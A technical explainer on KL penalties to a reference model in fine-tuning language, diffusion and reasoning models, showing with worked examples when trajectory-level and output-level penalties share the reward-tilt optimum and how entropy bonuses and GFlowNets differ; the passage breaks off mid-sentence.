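# What a KL penalty to a reference model preserves on trajectories and on outputs

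## What is a KL penalty, and where can it be applied?

A Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty penalizes a model for moving away from a reference model. Developers use it when they fine-tune generative AI systems such as chatbots and image generators. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large dataset and adjusts it toward a narrower goal. Developers often express that goal as a reward, a number that scores each output, such as a rating of how helpful a reply is, a check on whether a mathematical answer is right, or a prediction of how much people will like a picture. Reinforcement learning then changes the model so that its outputs score higher.

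When a language model is trained on reward alone, the optimal distribution puts all of its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on a few texts that tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward function would prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. In practice, the model's text becomes repetitive and less fluent, which researchers have seen in translation, summarisation, story generation and code.

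The usual remedy is to keep a frozen reference model, normally the model before fine-tuning, and subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the reference. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which Ziegler and colleagues applied to language models in 2019. Dymetman notes that some recent recipes for training long reasoning drop the penalty as too conservative. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, keeps it and finds that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths.

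### Measuring the distance

Write P for the reference model's distribution and Q for the fine-tuned model's. The KL divergence of Q from P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y)/P(y)],

with the sum running over everything the model could produce. In words: draw a sample from Q, ask how much more probable Q makes it than P does, take the logarithm, and average.

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways. The reference model gives answer A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. After fine-tuning, the shares are 20%, 64% and 16%. The probability ratios are 0.4 for A and 1.6 for both B and C, so with natural logarithms

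KL(Q‖P) = 0.2 × log 0.4 + 0.8 × log 1.6 ≈ −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193.

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if Q can produce something that P cannot, so a model under a KL penalty can only reweight what the reference model could already generate.

The KL divergence depends on which model's samples it averages over. Averaging over the reference model's samples instead gives KL(P‖Q), which is 0.223 in the same example. The two directions differ more if the fine-tuned model never answers C, and answers A 20% and B 80% of the time. KL(Q‖P) is then 0.371, while KL(P‖Q) is infinite. The fine-tuning literature calls KL(Q‖P) the reverse KL and KL(P‖Q) the forward KL, and the usual penalty is the reverse one. It takes little compute to estimate, because training already draws samples from the fine-tuned model. Its penalty for losing a rare behaviour is finite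 and sometimes very small.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the contrast similarly. Forward KL penalises a model for giving too little probability to what the reference supports, while reverse KL penalises it for generating what the reference gives low probability. In the paper's test on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the reverse penalty worked better for mathematics. The paper suggests this is because the forward penalty kept the model's choices more random than was useful for the task. The result might not carry over to tasks that call for varied outputs.

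### The objective and its solution

With a reward r and a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty, fine-tuning tries to maximise

J(Q) = E_Q[r] − β KL(Q‖P),

where E_Q[r] is the average reward of the fine-tuned model's samples. This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Define a new distribution by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that they sum to one:

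P*(y) = P(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ P(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is the reward tilt. It exists whenever the reward has an upper bound, since Z is then finite. Now measure the distance from Q to the tilt rather than to the reference. Taking logarithms in the definition of P* gives

log [Q(y)/P*(y)] = log [Q(y)/P(y)] − r(y)/β + log Z.

Averaging both sides over samples from Q turns the left side into KL(Q‖P*) and the right side into KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[r]/β + log Z. Multiplying by β and rearranging, as Dymetman does, leaves

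J(Q) = β log Z − β KL(Q‖P*).

The first term does not depend on Q. The second is never positive and is zero only when Q equals P*, so the reward tilt is the unique optimum. If the network cannot represent P* exactly, maximising J still means finding the distribution it can represent that has the smallest reverse KL to P*.

The fine-tuned model in the three-answer example is in fact a reward tilt. Let B and C be right and earn a reward of 1, let A be wrong and earn 0, and choose β ≈ 0.721 so that exp(1/β) = 4. Multiplying the reference shares by 1, 4 and 4 gives 0.5, 1.6 and 0.4, which sum to Z = 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 yields 20%, 64% and 16%. Other ways of answering score lower:

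| Distribution over A, B, C | Average reward | KL from the reference | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model: 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Reward tilt: 20%, 64%, 16% | 0.8 | 0.193 | 0.661 |
| Right answers only, in the reference's proportions: 0%, 80%, 20% | 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Always B: 0%, 100%, 0% | 1 | 0.916 | 0.339 |

The reference model produces B four times as often as C, and the tilt keeps that ratio because the two earn the same reward. Raising β moves the optimum toward the reference, while lowering it toward zero moves the optimum toward the third row, which is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out.

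In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) states the same result for any context and outcome. These can be a prompt and a full response, or a partial text and its next token. The frozen reference in that paper is the recent checkpoint that generated the training data, so the reference doesn't have to be the original model.

The rearranged objective involves a second divergence, from Q to the tilt, which is also a reverse KL. Minimising the forward KL would require samples from the tilt, which are not available before training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this kind of intractability as the reason standard training uses reverse KL. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) caution against relying here on the common description that reverse KL "seeks modes" and forward KL "covers" them. Replacing the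 penalty with a forward KL changes the target distribution as well as how training approaches it, and the new target need not cover much either.

### The tilt as a Bayesian posterior

The formula for the tilt has the same form as Bayes' rule, a prior P multiplied by a factor that favours some outcomes over others, then divided by a constant. Korbak and colleagues introduce an event, "this sample is optimal", and give it probability exp(r) for a sample with reward r (taking β = 1). Conditioning the reference model on this event gives the reward tilt. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilt is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The KL-penalised objective is a standard lower bound on the log probability of the event, so training with it is variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution to a posterior that is hard to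 sample from directly.

Treating exp(r/β) as a probability requires rewards of zero or below, because a probability cannot exceed one. Subtracting the maximum reward from every score ensures this without changing the tilt, since Z absorbs the constant. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) restate a folklore result that if you draw samples from the reference model and keep each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), the kept samples follow the reward tilt exactly. Of 1,000 answers in the example, about 500 are A, 400 are B and 100 are C. Keeping all the right answers (B and C) and a quarter of the wrong ones (A) leaves about 125, 400 and 100, or 20%, 64% and 16%.

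On the Bayesian view, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the safety of models trained to predict text, notes that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update. Korbak and colleagues see another advantage in this view, which is that it separates the questions of which distribution one wants and how well training approximates it, while reinforcement learning combines them. They also concede that it gives little help in choosing β and does not explain some regularities in real training runs. The identity is not in doubt, but it describes the optimum, and a training run may stop well short of that.

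### Three generators

The derivation holds for any kind of y, including a finished picture or the complete record of how the model made it. Most generative models work in steps, so each run has a start X_0, an output X_T that people use and reward, and a trajectory, which is the full sequence of steps from X_0 to X_T. The trajectory KL compares Q and P over whole trajectories, while the output KL compares them over outputs alone.

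| Generator | Start | Trajectory | Output | Probability of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Prompt | Prompt and every token after it | The full response | Product of the token probabilities |
| Diffusion or flow model | Random noise | Noise, partly formed images, finished image | The finished image | Total over all paths that end in that image |
| Reasoning model | Question | Question, reasoning trace, answer | The answer | Sum over all traces that could precede it |

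A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. If the reward applies to the full response, the output contains every token the model sampled, so the trajectory and the output are the same.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image emerges. Flow models also turn noise into an image, but they do it by following a learned velocity field. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, treat each denoising step as a decision, so they can apply reinforcement learning to the whole sequence. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, fine-tune a diffusion model that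 generates crystal structures instead of images, and they add a KL term to preserve what the model learned about materials in its original training.

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its thinking before it answers. This trace consists of tokens like any other text, but the reward usually depends only on the answer, so here "output" means only the answer.

### Why developers charge the trajectory

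The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its start times the probability of each step given what came before. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the log ratio between Q and P for a trajectory is the sum of the log ratios for its steps. The trajectory KL therefore splits into terms that can be computed during generation, which for a language model are token log ratios. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a model trained to reason, describes two ways to use them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt, adds an estimate of the KL directly to the training loss.

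Each step of a diffusion model is typically a draw from a normal distribution whose mean the network computes. If the trained model and the reference model use the same variance, the KL for a step is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance. Uehara and colleagues start with an objective that has a penalty on the finished output, then optimise one that sums the penalties over steps. This substitution is exact only under a condition on the starting noise.

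The probability of the finished image is harder to compute because many denoising paths can end in the same image, and its probability is the total over all of them. Anil and colleagues call the resulting KL intractable and report that some practitioners omit the penalty, while others use the trajectory KL, which is never smaller than the output KL. They also show that one can still aim for the output's reward tilt without computing any image's probability, by sampling from the reference model, keeping samples according to their reward, and training on those samples. When β is small, however, the acceptance rule discards nearly every sample, and the common fix of always keeping a fixed share of the best samples amounts to using a reshaped reward.

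Reasoning models raise the same problem in discrete form. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes the probability of an answer as a sum over all possible traces, where each term is the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer given that trace. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, so the sum has too many terms to compute. Asking the model the same question a thousand times would give a fair estimate of the probability that it answers "42". But training needs the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that samples do not give an unbiased estimate of this gradient. Both papers therefore optimise a lower bound on the log-probability.

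Trajectories are therefore the more convenient place to apply the penalty, but the choice affects which changes are penalized. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by trial and error the other half, and reaches 42 either way. After fine-tuning, it uses algebra every time. Its answers have not changed, so the output KL is zero, while the trajectory KL is log 2, or about 0.693. A penalty on trajectories would penalize this change whether or not anyone cares about the method, and a penalty on outputs would not. Does each penalty preserve how often the reference model P produces each output, the routes by which it gets there, the starting points of those routes, or only some of these?

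## When do trajectory and output penalties have the same optimum?

Trajectory and output penalties lead to the same distribution over outputs, the reward tilt, if fine-tuning can change every random choice in the generation process, including the first. The trajectory penalty also determines how the model reaches each output, which the output penalty does not. At the trajectory penalty's optimum, the fine-tuned model reaches each output by the same trajectories as the reference model, in the same proportions.

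### Splitting the trajectory KL in two

Write τ for a whole trajectory and y for the output at its end. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its output times the probability of the path given that output:

Q(τ) = Q(y) Q(τ|y) and P(τ) = P(y) P(τ|y).

The second factor is the bridge given the output. If 80% of the runs that end in y took the path τ, then Q(τ|y) = 0.8. Dividing the first equation by the second, taking logarithms and averaging over samples from Q gives

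KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_T‖P_T) + E_{y∼Q_T}[KL(Q(·|y)‖P(·|y))],

where Q_T and P_T are the two models' output distributions. In words, the trajectory KL is the output KL plus the average KL between the two models' path distributions given the output. This is an instance of the chain rule for KL divergence. Since the path term is never negative, the trajectory KL is at least as large as the output KL. The two are equal exactly when Q keeps P's paths for every output that Q produces. For a model that switches from a mix of methods to algebra alone without changing its answers, the output term is zero and the path term is the whole 0.693.

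In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) see it as a drawback that the trajectory penalty applies to such changes. They still use a trajectory penalty in their training, partly for stability and partly because, at the optimum, it does not conflict with an objective on outputs.

To see why there is no conflict, put the identity into the fine-tuning objective. With a reward that depends only on the output, the objective under a trajectory penalty becomes

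J(Q) = {E_{Q_T}[r(y)] − β KL(Q_T‖P_T)} − β E_{y∼Q_T}[KL(Q(·|y)‖P(·|y))].

The part in braces is the objective under an output penalty. If Q is free, one can choose its output distribution and its paths given each output separately. Copying P's paths makes the last term zero, whatever the outputs are. That leaves the output objective, and its unique solution is the reward tilt. The best path distribution is therefore

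Q*(τ) = P(τ) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with the same Z as for the output problem. All paths to the same output gain or lose probability by the same factor, so their proportions don't change.

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove the result for diffusion models this way in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*. Passaro and colleagues show that the argument about paths holds for any objective that depends only on the distribution of outputs, even if it doesn't score each output separately, such as one with a bonus for variety among the images.

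### An example with three paths

Suppose a reference model has two paths to output A, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and one path to output B, with probability 0.5. Let exp(r/β) be 3 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying each path's probability by its output's value of exp(r/β) gives weights of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 2, gives the optimal path probabilities of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. Output A has probability 0.75 at this optimum, and its two paths keep their 4:1 ratio. The table compares this optimum with other distributions over the three paths, with objectives in units of β.

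| Path probabilities (common path to A, rare path to A, path to B) | Output KL | Trajectory KL | Objective with output penalty | Objective with trajectory penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
| Optimum: 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Rare path dropped: 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.298 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Ratio reversed: 0.15, 0.6, 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.755 | 0.693 | 0.069 |

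The last three rows have identical outputs, so an output penalty scores them equally. "The same optimum" therefore means the same output distribution. Infinitely many path distributions are optimal under an output penalty, but only one of them is optimal under the trajectory penalty. Departing from that one can lower the objective substantially. Dropping the rare path to A lowers it by more than producing A more often raised it, which leaves the objective below that of the untouched reference.

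### The rule for each step

Real models generate one step at a time, so a developer needs to know what the optimum looks like at each step. Let X_t be the state after t steps, such as a half-denoised image or the text so far, and suppose it contains everything that matters for what comes next. Define

h_t(x) = E_P[exp(r(X_T)/β) | X_t = x],

the average of exp(r/β) over the outputs that the reference model would reach from x. At the final step, this is just exp(r/β) for the finished output. At the start, it is the starting value Z(x_0). In between, h for a state is the reference model's average of h over the next state:

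h_t(x) = Σ P(x′|x) h_{t+1}(x′), summing over next states x′.

The optimal model multiplies each transition probability by the ratio of h after the step to h before it:

Q*(x′|x) = P(x′|x) h_{t+1}(x′) / h_t(x).

The same reweighting applies to the start, giving Q*(x_0) = P(x_0) Z(x_0)/Z. The averaging property of h ensures that the new probabilities sum to one. Multiplying the factors along a whole trajectory confirms the rule, because each h in a numerator cancels with the same h in the next denominator. This leaves exp(r/β)/Z, the factor in the formula for Q*. This reweighting is called a Doob h-transform.

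The three-path example needs two choices. The model first picks L, with probability 0.4, or R, with probability 0.6. L always leads to A. R leads to A with probability 1/6 and to B otherwise, which gives the same three path probabilities as before.

| Choice | Reference probability | h before the choice | h after the choice | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.6 | 2 | 4/3 | 0.4 |
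| A, after R | 1/6 | 4/3 | 3 | 3/8 |
| B, after R | 5/6 | 4/3 | 1 | 5/8 |

Multiplying along the paths gives 0.6, 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 5/8 = 0.25, as it should.

Working backward from the output also gives the rule. The last step is a small version of the original problem, with the reward traded against the KL of a single choice. The solution is a tilt of that one step, and the best achievable value is β log h. This value becomes the reward for the step before, and so on back to the start. *Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses this derivation for image models.

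The value of a state therefore has to include the penalties from later steps. Yang and colleagues point out that DPOK, an earlier method for fine-tuning text-to-image models, uses only the current step's log ratio in each step's gradient term, while the exact gradient uses the sum of the log ratios from that step to the end. In the two-choice example, following DPOK's gradient until it reaches zero would give A a probability of about 0.731 instead of 0.75.

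### Where the rule comes from

The same structure appeared in control theory in 2005, in Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, which studies systems that move partly at random and that a controller can push at a cost. The controller tries to minimise the cost of pushing plus a cost that depends on where the system ends up. The lowest achievable total cost normally obeys a nonlinear equation that becomes intractable in high dimensions. Kappen wrote this total as −λ log ψ and showed that ψ obeys a linear equation. If there are no other costs along the way, ψ is the average of exp(−end cost/λ) over the places where the uncontrolled system would end up. If the reward is minus the end cost and λ = β, then ψ is h.

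The method requires a larger penalty for pushing in directions with less noise. This condition turns the quadratic penalty on pushing into a KL penalty. The KL for a diffusion step has the same property, since moving the mean increases the KL more where there is less noise.

Kappen's example of a particle that has to pass through one of two narrow slits shows how averaging over the future affects early steps. Far from the slits, noise could still carry the particle to either one, so the best control steers toward the middle. Aiming for a particular slit is best only when little time remains.

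Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) developed the version for discrete states. The controller rescales the transition probabilities directly and is penalized by the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the uncontrolled ones. The Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, becomes linear after taking the exponential of the optimal value. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* (2020) proves that choosing the best transitions one by one is equivalent to choosing the best distribution over whole trajectories.

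The ideas are older still. Kappen credits Schrödinger with the logarithmic transformation and Fleming with its first use in control. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the approach to work on quantum mechanics as a random process.

### What happens between the start and the output

The paper by Uehara and colleagues on continuous-time diffusion models carries these results over to fine-tuning. Such a model follows the equation dX = f(t, X) dt + σ(t) dW, in which the drift f says where the image is heading and W supplies the noise. The optimal fine-tuned model keeps the noise and adds

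σ(t)² ∇ log h_t(X)

to the drift. This pushes each partly formed image in the direction in which its prospects improve fastest. The paper warns against a tempting shortcut, which is to add the gradient of the reward itself at every step. The reward applies to finished images, and its slope at a half-denoised one doesn't show which finished images are likely to follow. The gradients of log h and r/β agree only at the final moment.

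The authors also work out the distribution at every intermediate time:

Q*_t(x) = P_t(x) h_t(x) / Z.

Summing Q* over everything that could happen before and after time t gives the formula, with the same constant Z at every t. At the final time, the formula gives the reward tilt on outputs. At the start, it gives a tilted distribution over starting noise, so unless all starts have the same value, the optimal model begins from a different noise distribution than the one it was pretrained with.

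While the distribution changes at every time, the conditional distributions looking backward do not. For any earlier time s and later time t, the paper proves that

Q*(X_s | X_t) = P(X_s | X_t).

This is because, once X_t is known, how the model got there has no further effect on the reward. All paths that lead to a given state x therefore share the factor h_t(x)/Z, which cancels. A second lemma extends this to the whole path given the output, which immediately implies that the bridge given both the start and the output is preserved. In the example, 80% of the runs that end in A pass through L both before and after fine-tuning. But the forward probabilities change, and the chance of reaching A from R rises from 1/6 to 3/8.

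Uehara and colleagues value bridge preservation because it helps to keep samples within the range of the pretrained model's data, but any finite KL already does this. The more distinctive benefit is for training. In a diffusion model, the backward conditionals describe how a finished image turns into noise. If the optimum preserves them, a developer can train on finished images by adding noise to them in the usual way, without storing the denoising paths that produced them. Passaro and colleagues name DiffusionNFT as one method that relies on this property. The property holds exactly only if the pretrained sampler is the reverse of the noising process, which a learned model can only approximate. The fine-tuning tutorial by Uehara and colleagues proves the discrete-time version and uses it to build another method, path consistency learning.

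### The conditions

The proof relies on several assumptions, and the example can show what goes wrong without them.

The two penalties have the same optimum only if the reward depends on the output alone. Suppose a bonus for the rare path to A raises its exp(r/β) from 3 to 6. The path weights become 1.2, 0.6 and 0.5, and the ratio between the two paths to A falls from 4:1 to 2:1. A reward for good intermediate steps or a penalty for long reasoning also changes the relative weights of paths to the same output, often on purpose.

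The two penalties have the same optimum only if training can adjust every random choice. If L and R were starting points that training could not reweight, L would stay at 0.4, and A would reach only 0.625 instead of 0.75.

The coefficient β also has to be the same at every step, including the start. The chain rule gives the KL terms of the individual steps equal weights, so a sum with unequal weights is not a multiple of the trajectory KL. If the coefficient for the choice between L and R were half the coefficient for the later choice, the optimum would multiply the probabilities of L and R by h² instead of h, and the probability of A would be about 0.857. The main objective printed in the continuous-time paper mistakenly gives the KL term at the start half the proper coefficient, but the proof uses the full coefficient, which the result requires.

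Finally, the model has to be able to represent the optimum. With a trajectory penalty, a limitation that affects only the paths can change the outputs. For example, if a network can only divide its A runs evenly between the two paths, the best probability for A is still 0.75 with an output penalty, but about 0.706 with a trajectory penalty. It is lower because the even split differs from the reference model's, which adds to the penalty for reaching A.

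Diffusion models nearly meet this last condition, but not exactly, because multiplying the normal distribution for a step by h generally produces something that is not normal. Yang and colleagues note that the exact optimal steps are generally intractable to sample from, so they train an ordinary diffusion model to reproduce the optimal outputs instead. The mismatch shrinks as the steps get smaller. In continuous time, changing the drift is enough, and Uehara and colleagues verify this with a second proof, which checks that the adjusted drift produces the tilted distribution at every time. In practice, error remains from using finite steps, from the limits of the network and from estimating the starting values. A run that stops short of the optimum may also have changed the paths.

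### Other divergences

Some methods replace KL with another measure of distance. Many of these are f-divergences, which take the ratio w = Q/P, apply a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and average the result over the reference model:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)].

The choice f(w) = w log w gives the usual KL, f(w) = −log w gives the forward KL, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

If the penalty applies to whole trajectories, all of these have the same optimum as their output versions. The reference model's average of w over the paths to an output y is Q(y)/P(y), the ratio for the output itself. Because f is convex, the average of f(w) over those paths is at least f of that ratio. The trajectory divergence is therefore never smaller than the output divergence, and the two are equal if w is the same for every path to a given output. That again means keeping the reference model's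 distribution over the paths to each output. So for any distribution over outputs, keeping the reference model's path distribution gives the smallest trajectory penalty, which equals the output penalty.

Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by solving directly for the optimal w, which depends on the trajectory only through the final reward. The weight is exponential for KL and takes other forms for other divergences. Changing the divergence therefore usually changes the target distribution, but the trajectory and output versions still have the same optimum.

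Yang and colleagues state that for divergences other than KL, summing the divergence over individual steps typically gives a different optimum from applying it to whole trajectories. In the three-path example, with a reward of 2β for A and 0 for B, a chi-squared penalty on whole trajectories gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25, the same as the earlier KL result. If we instead penalize the choice between L and R and the choice after R separately, and average the total penalty over the fine-tuned model's runs, the optimum becomes about 0.583, 0.127 and 0.289. The probability of output A drops from 0.75 to 0.711, and the ratio between its two paths rises from 4:1 to about 4.6:1.

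With the step-by-step chi-squared penalty, the result also depends on how the process is divided into steps. Suppose the model first chooses between A and B and then, if it chose A, picks one of A's two paths. The three paths still have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, but the penalty now gives A a probability of 0.75 and keeps the 4:1 ratio between its two paths. With KL, every division into steps gives the same result, because the logarithm turns the product of the step ratios into a sum.

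*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extends linearly solvable control from KL to the Rényi divergences, which include KL as a special case. The result concerns which step-by-step problems are easy to solve, not whether their solutions match those of an output penalty.

The forward KL between the two trajectory distributions splits into a sum over steps only if the steps are measured at states sampled from the reference model. Training usually samples from the fine-tuned model. Adding up per-step forward KLs along those samples gives a different quantity, so the guarantee of agreement with the output version no longer applies.

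## Does it matter how many paths lead to an output?

The number of paths to an output does not matter when the penalty is a KL divergence from a reference model, because the reference model's probability for that output already sums over all the paths to it. If training uses an entropy bonus instead, the number does matter, because the bonus rewards spreading probability over trajectories and so favours outputs that have many of them. The two methods are easy to confuse because both weight trajectories by exp(r/β).

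### What an entropy bonus does

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in its basic form, has no reference model. It maximises

E_Q[r] + β H(Q), with H(Q) = −Σ Q(τ) log Q(τ),

where the sum runs over complete trajectories. Algorithms usually add the entropy of each choice along the way, and if only the model's own choices are random, the average total is the entropy of the trajectory. The optimal model samples each trajectory in proportion to exp(r/β). If the reward depends only on the output, all paths to an output y have the same weight, so an output with n(y) paths has the probability

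Q*(y) = n(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Σ n(y′) exp(r(y′)/β).

Suppose a developer wants to sample outputs in proportion to exp(r/β), which is 3 for A and 1 for B. A should then make up 3/4 of the samples. But if two paths lead to A and one leads to B, the three paths have weights 3, 3 and 1, so A makes up 6/7.

Bengio, Jain and colleagues proved this formula in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021). They wanted to generate varied batches of promising molecules for laboratory tests, with each molecule's probability proportional to its score. A program that builds molecules piece by piece can usually build the same molecule in several orders, and larger molecules have more possible orders. They warn that larger molecules can therefore become exponentially more likely than smaller ones. If pieces could be added in any order, a molecule with six different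 pieces would have 720 paths and one with five would have 120. Having n paths instead of one has the same effect as an extra reward of β log n, which is about 6.6β for 720 paths.

*Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three small molecules. A program builds each molecule by choosing one of two fragments and then adding another. One molecule contains both fragments, so the program can build it in either order, while the other two have one path each. If all three have the same reward, each should have a probability of 1/3. With an entropy bonus, the molecule with two paths gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each.

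The bias disappears if every output has the same number of paths, since the common factor cancels. For example, a program that fills in n variables in any order has n! paths to every complete assignment.

### Why this does not contradict the equivalence result

At first sight, the 6/7 seems to conflict with the result that trajectory and output penalties have the same optimum. The conflict disappears once the entropy bonus is written as a KL penalty. Let U be the uniform distribution over the N possible complete paths. Then

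H(Q) = log N − KL(Q‖U).

Maximising entropy is therefore the same as minimising the trajectory KL from U. The equivalence result applies, so the optimal output distribution is U's output distribution tilted by the reward. U gives A a probability of 2/3 because two of the three paths lead there. Multiplying 2/3 by 3 and 1/3 by 1 gives weights of 2 and 1/3, so A's share is 6/7. It would be the intended 3/4 if the reference were uniform over outputs.

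A third possibility is a KL penalty toward a model that picks uniformly among the options at each step. Deleu (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Generative Flow Networks* that this generally differs from an entropy bonus. In the two-choice example from the previous section, where L leads to A and R leads to a second choice between A and B, uniform choices at each step give the three paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, rather than 1/3 each.

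| Regularisation | Reference probabilities of the paths L–A, R–A, R–B | Reference share of A | Optimal path probabilities | Optimal share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL to the earlier reference model | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | 3/4 |
| Entropy bonus on the path | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 | 6/7 |
| KL to uniform choices at each step | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 9/10 |

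All three rows are reward tilts that differ only in the reference, or "anchor". Deleu proves the same for any reference, so the number of paths has no separate effect. If a developer split one of the reference model's paths into ten equivalent ones that shared its probability, the optimal outputs would stay the same under the KL penalty but not under the entropy bonus.

*Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026) also uses a reference chosen for its entropy, in models that generate an action through a series of hidden steps. Computing the entropy of the final action would require the action's probability, which is unavailable, so the method penalises the KL from a high-entropy reference process over whole paths. The outputs of that process determine which actions the regularisation favours.

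### Correcting for the number of paths

An entropy bonus can still produce the intended outputs if the reward includes a correction. The correction uses backward probabilities, written P_B(x|x′), which say how likely x is to have been the previous state if the current state is x′. The developer can choose these freely, as long as they sum to one over the possible previous states. Multiplying them back along a path from the output y gives P_B(τ|y), a distribution over the paths to y. The corrected reward is

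r(y) + β log P_B(τ|y).

With this reward, the weight of a path is exp(r/β) × P_B(τ|y). Since P_B(τ|y) sums to one over the paths to y, their total weight is exp(r/β), however many there are. Deleu and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.1, which generalises an earlier result from *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023).

If each of A's two paths in the example has backward probability 1/2, the path weights become 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and A's share is 3/4, as intended. An uneven split gives A the same share. With backward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 2.4, 0.6 and 1, so the path probabilities are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. These match the first row of the table because the corrected entropy bonus is, up to a constant, a KL penalty to a reference that samples an output uniformly and then samples a path to it according to P_B. The earlier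 reference model has this form, with equally likely outputs and a 4:1 ratio between the paths to A.

The backward probabilities therefore affect how the model reaches its outputs but not how often it produces them. A simple choice is to make all possible previous states equally likely. Another is to set P_B(x|x′) = n(x)/n(x′), where n(x) is the number of paths from the start to x. Along any path to an output y, these fractions multiply to 1/n(y), so all paths to y are equally likely. Deleu credits Mohammadpour and colleagues with proving that this choice maximises the entropy of the path distribution.

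The correction must scale with β. Tiapkin and colleagues state their theorem for β = 1 and warn that changing the entropy coefficient without rescaling the correction brings back a bias. For example, if β = 2 but the added term is only log P_B(τ|y), each path to A has a weight of 3/√2, and A's share is about 0.81. The theory also assumes that the model's choices fully determine the next state. Deleu and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to guarantee a solution for random environments in which several paths lead to the same object.

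### Generative flow networks

Bengio and colleagues solved the problem differently, with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet treats the possible paths as a network of pipes. Fluid enters at the start and leaves at the outputs, and the amount leaving at each output is exp(r/β), which GFlowNet papers call the reward. At every state in between, the flow in must equal the flow out. The model picks each next step with a probability equal to that step's share of the flow out of the current state.

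In the two-choice example, 3 units must leave at A and 1 at B, so 4 units enter at the start. Suppose 1.5 units reach A through L and 1.5 through R. Then 2.5 units flow through R, and the model picks L with probability 1.5/4 = 0.375. After R, it picks A with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The total probability of A is 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.75. Other ways of dividing A's 3 units between L and R also satisfy the flow conditions, and each corresponds to a choice of backward probabilities.

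Tiapkin and colleagues showed that GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning are equivalent in general once the reward includes the correction. Researchers initially thought this was true only if every output had a single path. With this correction and β = 1, the logarithm of the flow through a state is the best achievable value from that state. A model's shortfall in value is its trajectory KL from the optimum, which is an upper bound on the output KL, so a nearly optimal model also has nearly the right output distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues argue that the reinforcement learning baselines in the first GFlowNet study did poorly partly because they used no correction.

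Deleu and colleagues went on to show that several training methods from the two fields are the same apart from a constant factor. Trajectory balance, a common GFlowNet loss, compares the forward and backward probabilities of a whole path. It matches path consistency learning, a reinforcement learning method. Detailed balance, which makes the comparison for a single step, matches soft Q-learning. They tested both pairs, along with the popular soft actor-critic algorithm, on three tasks:

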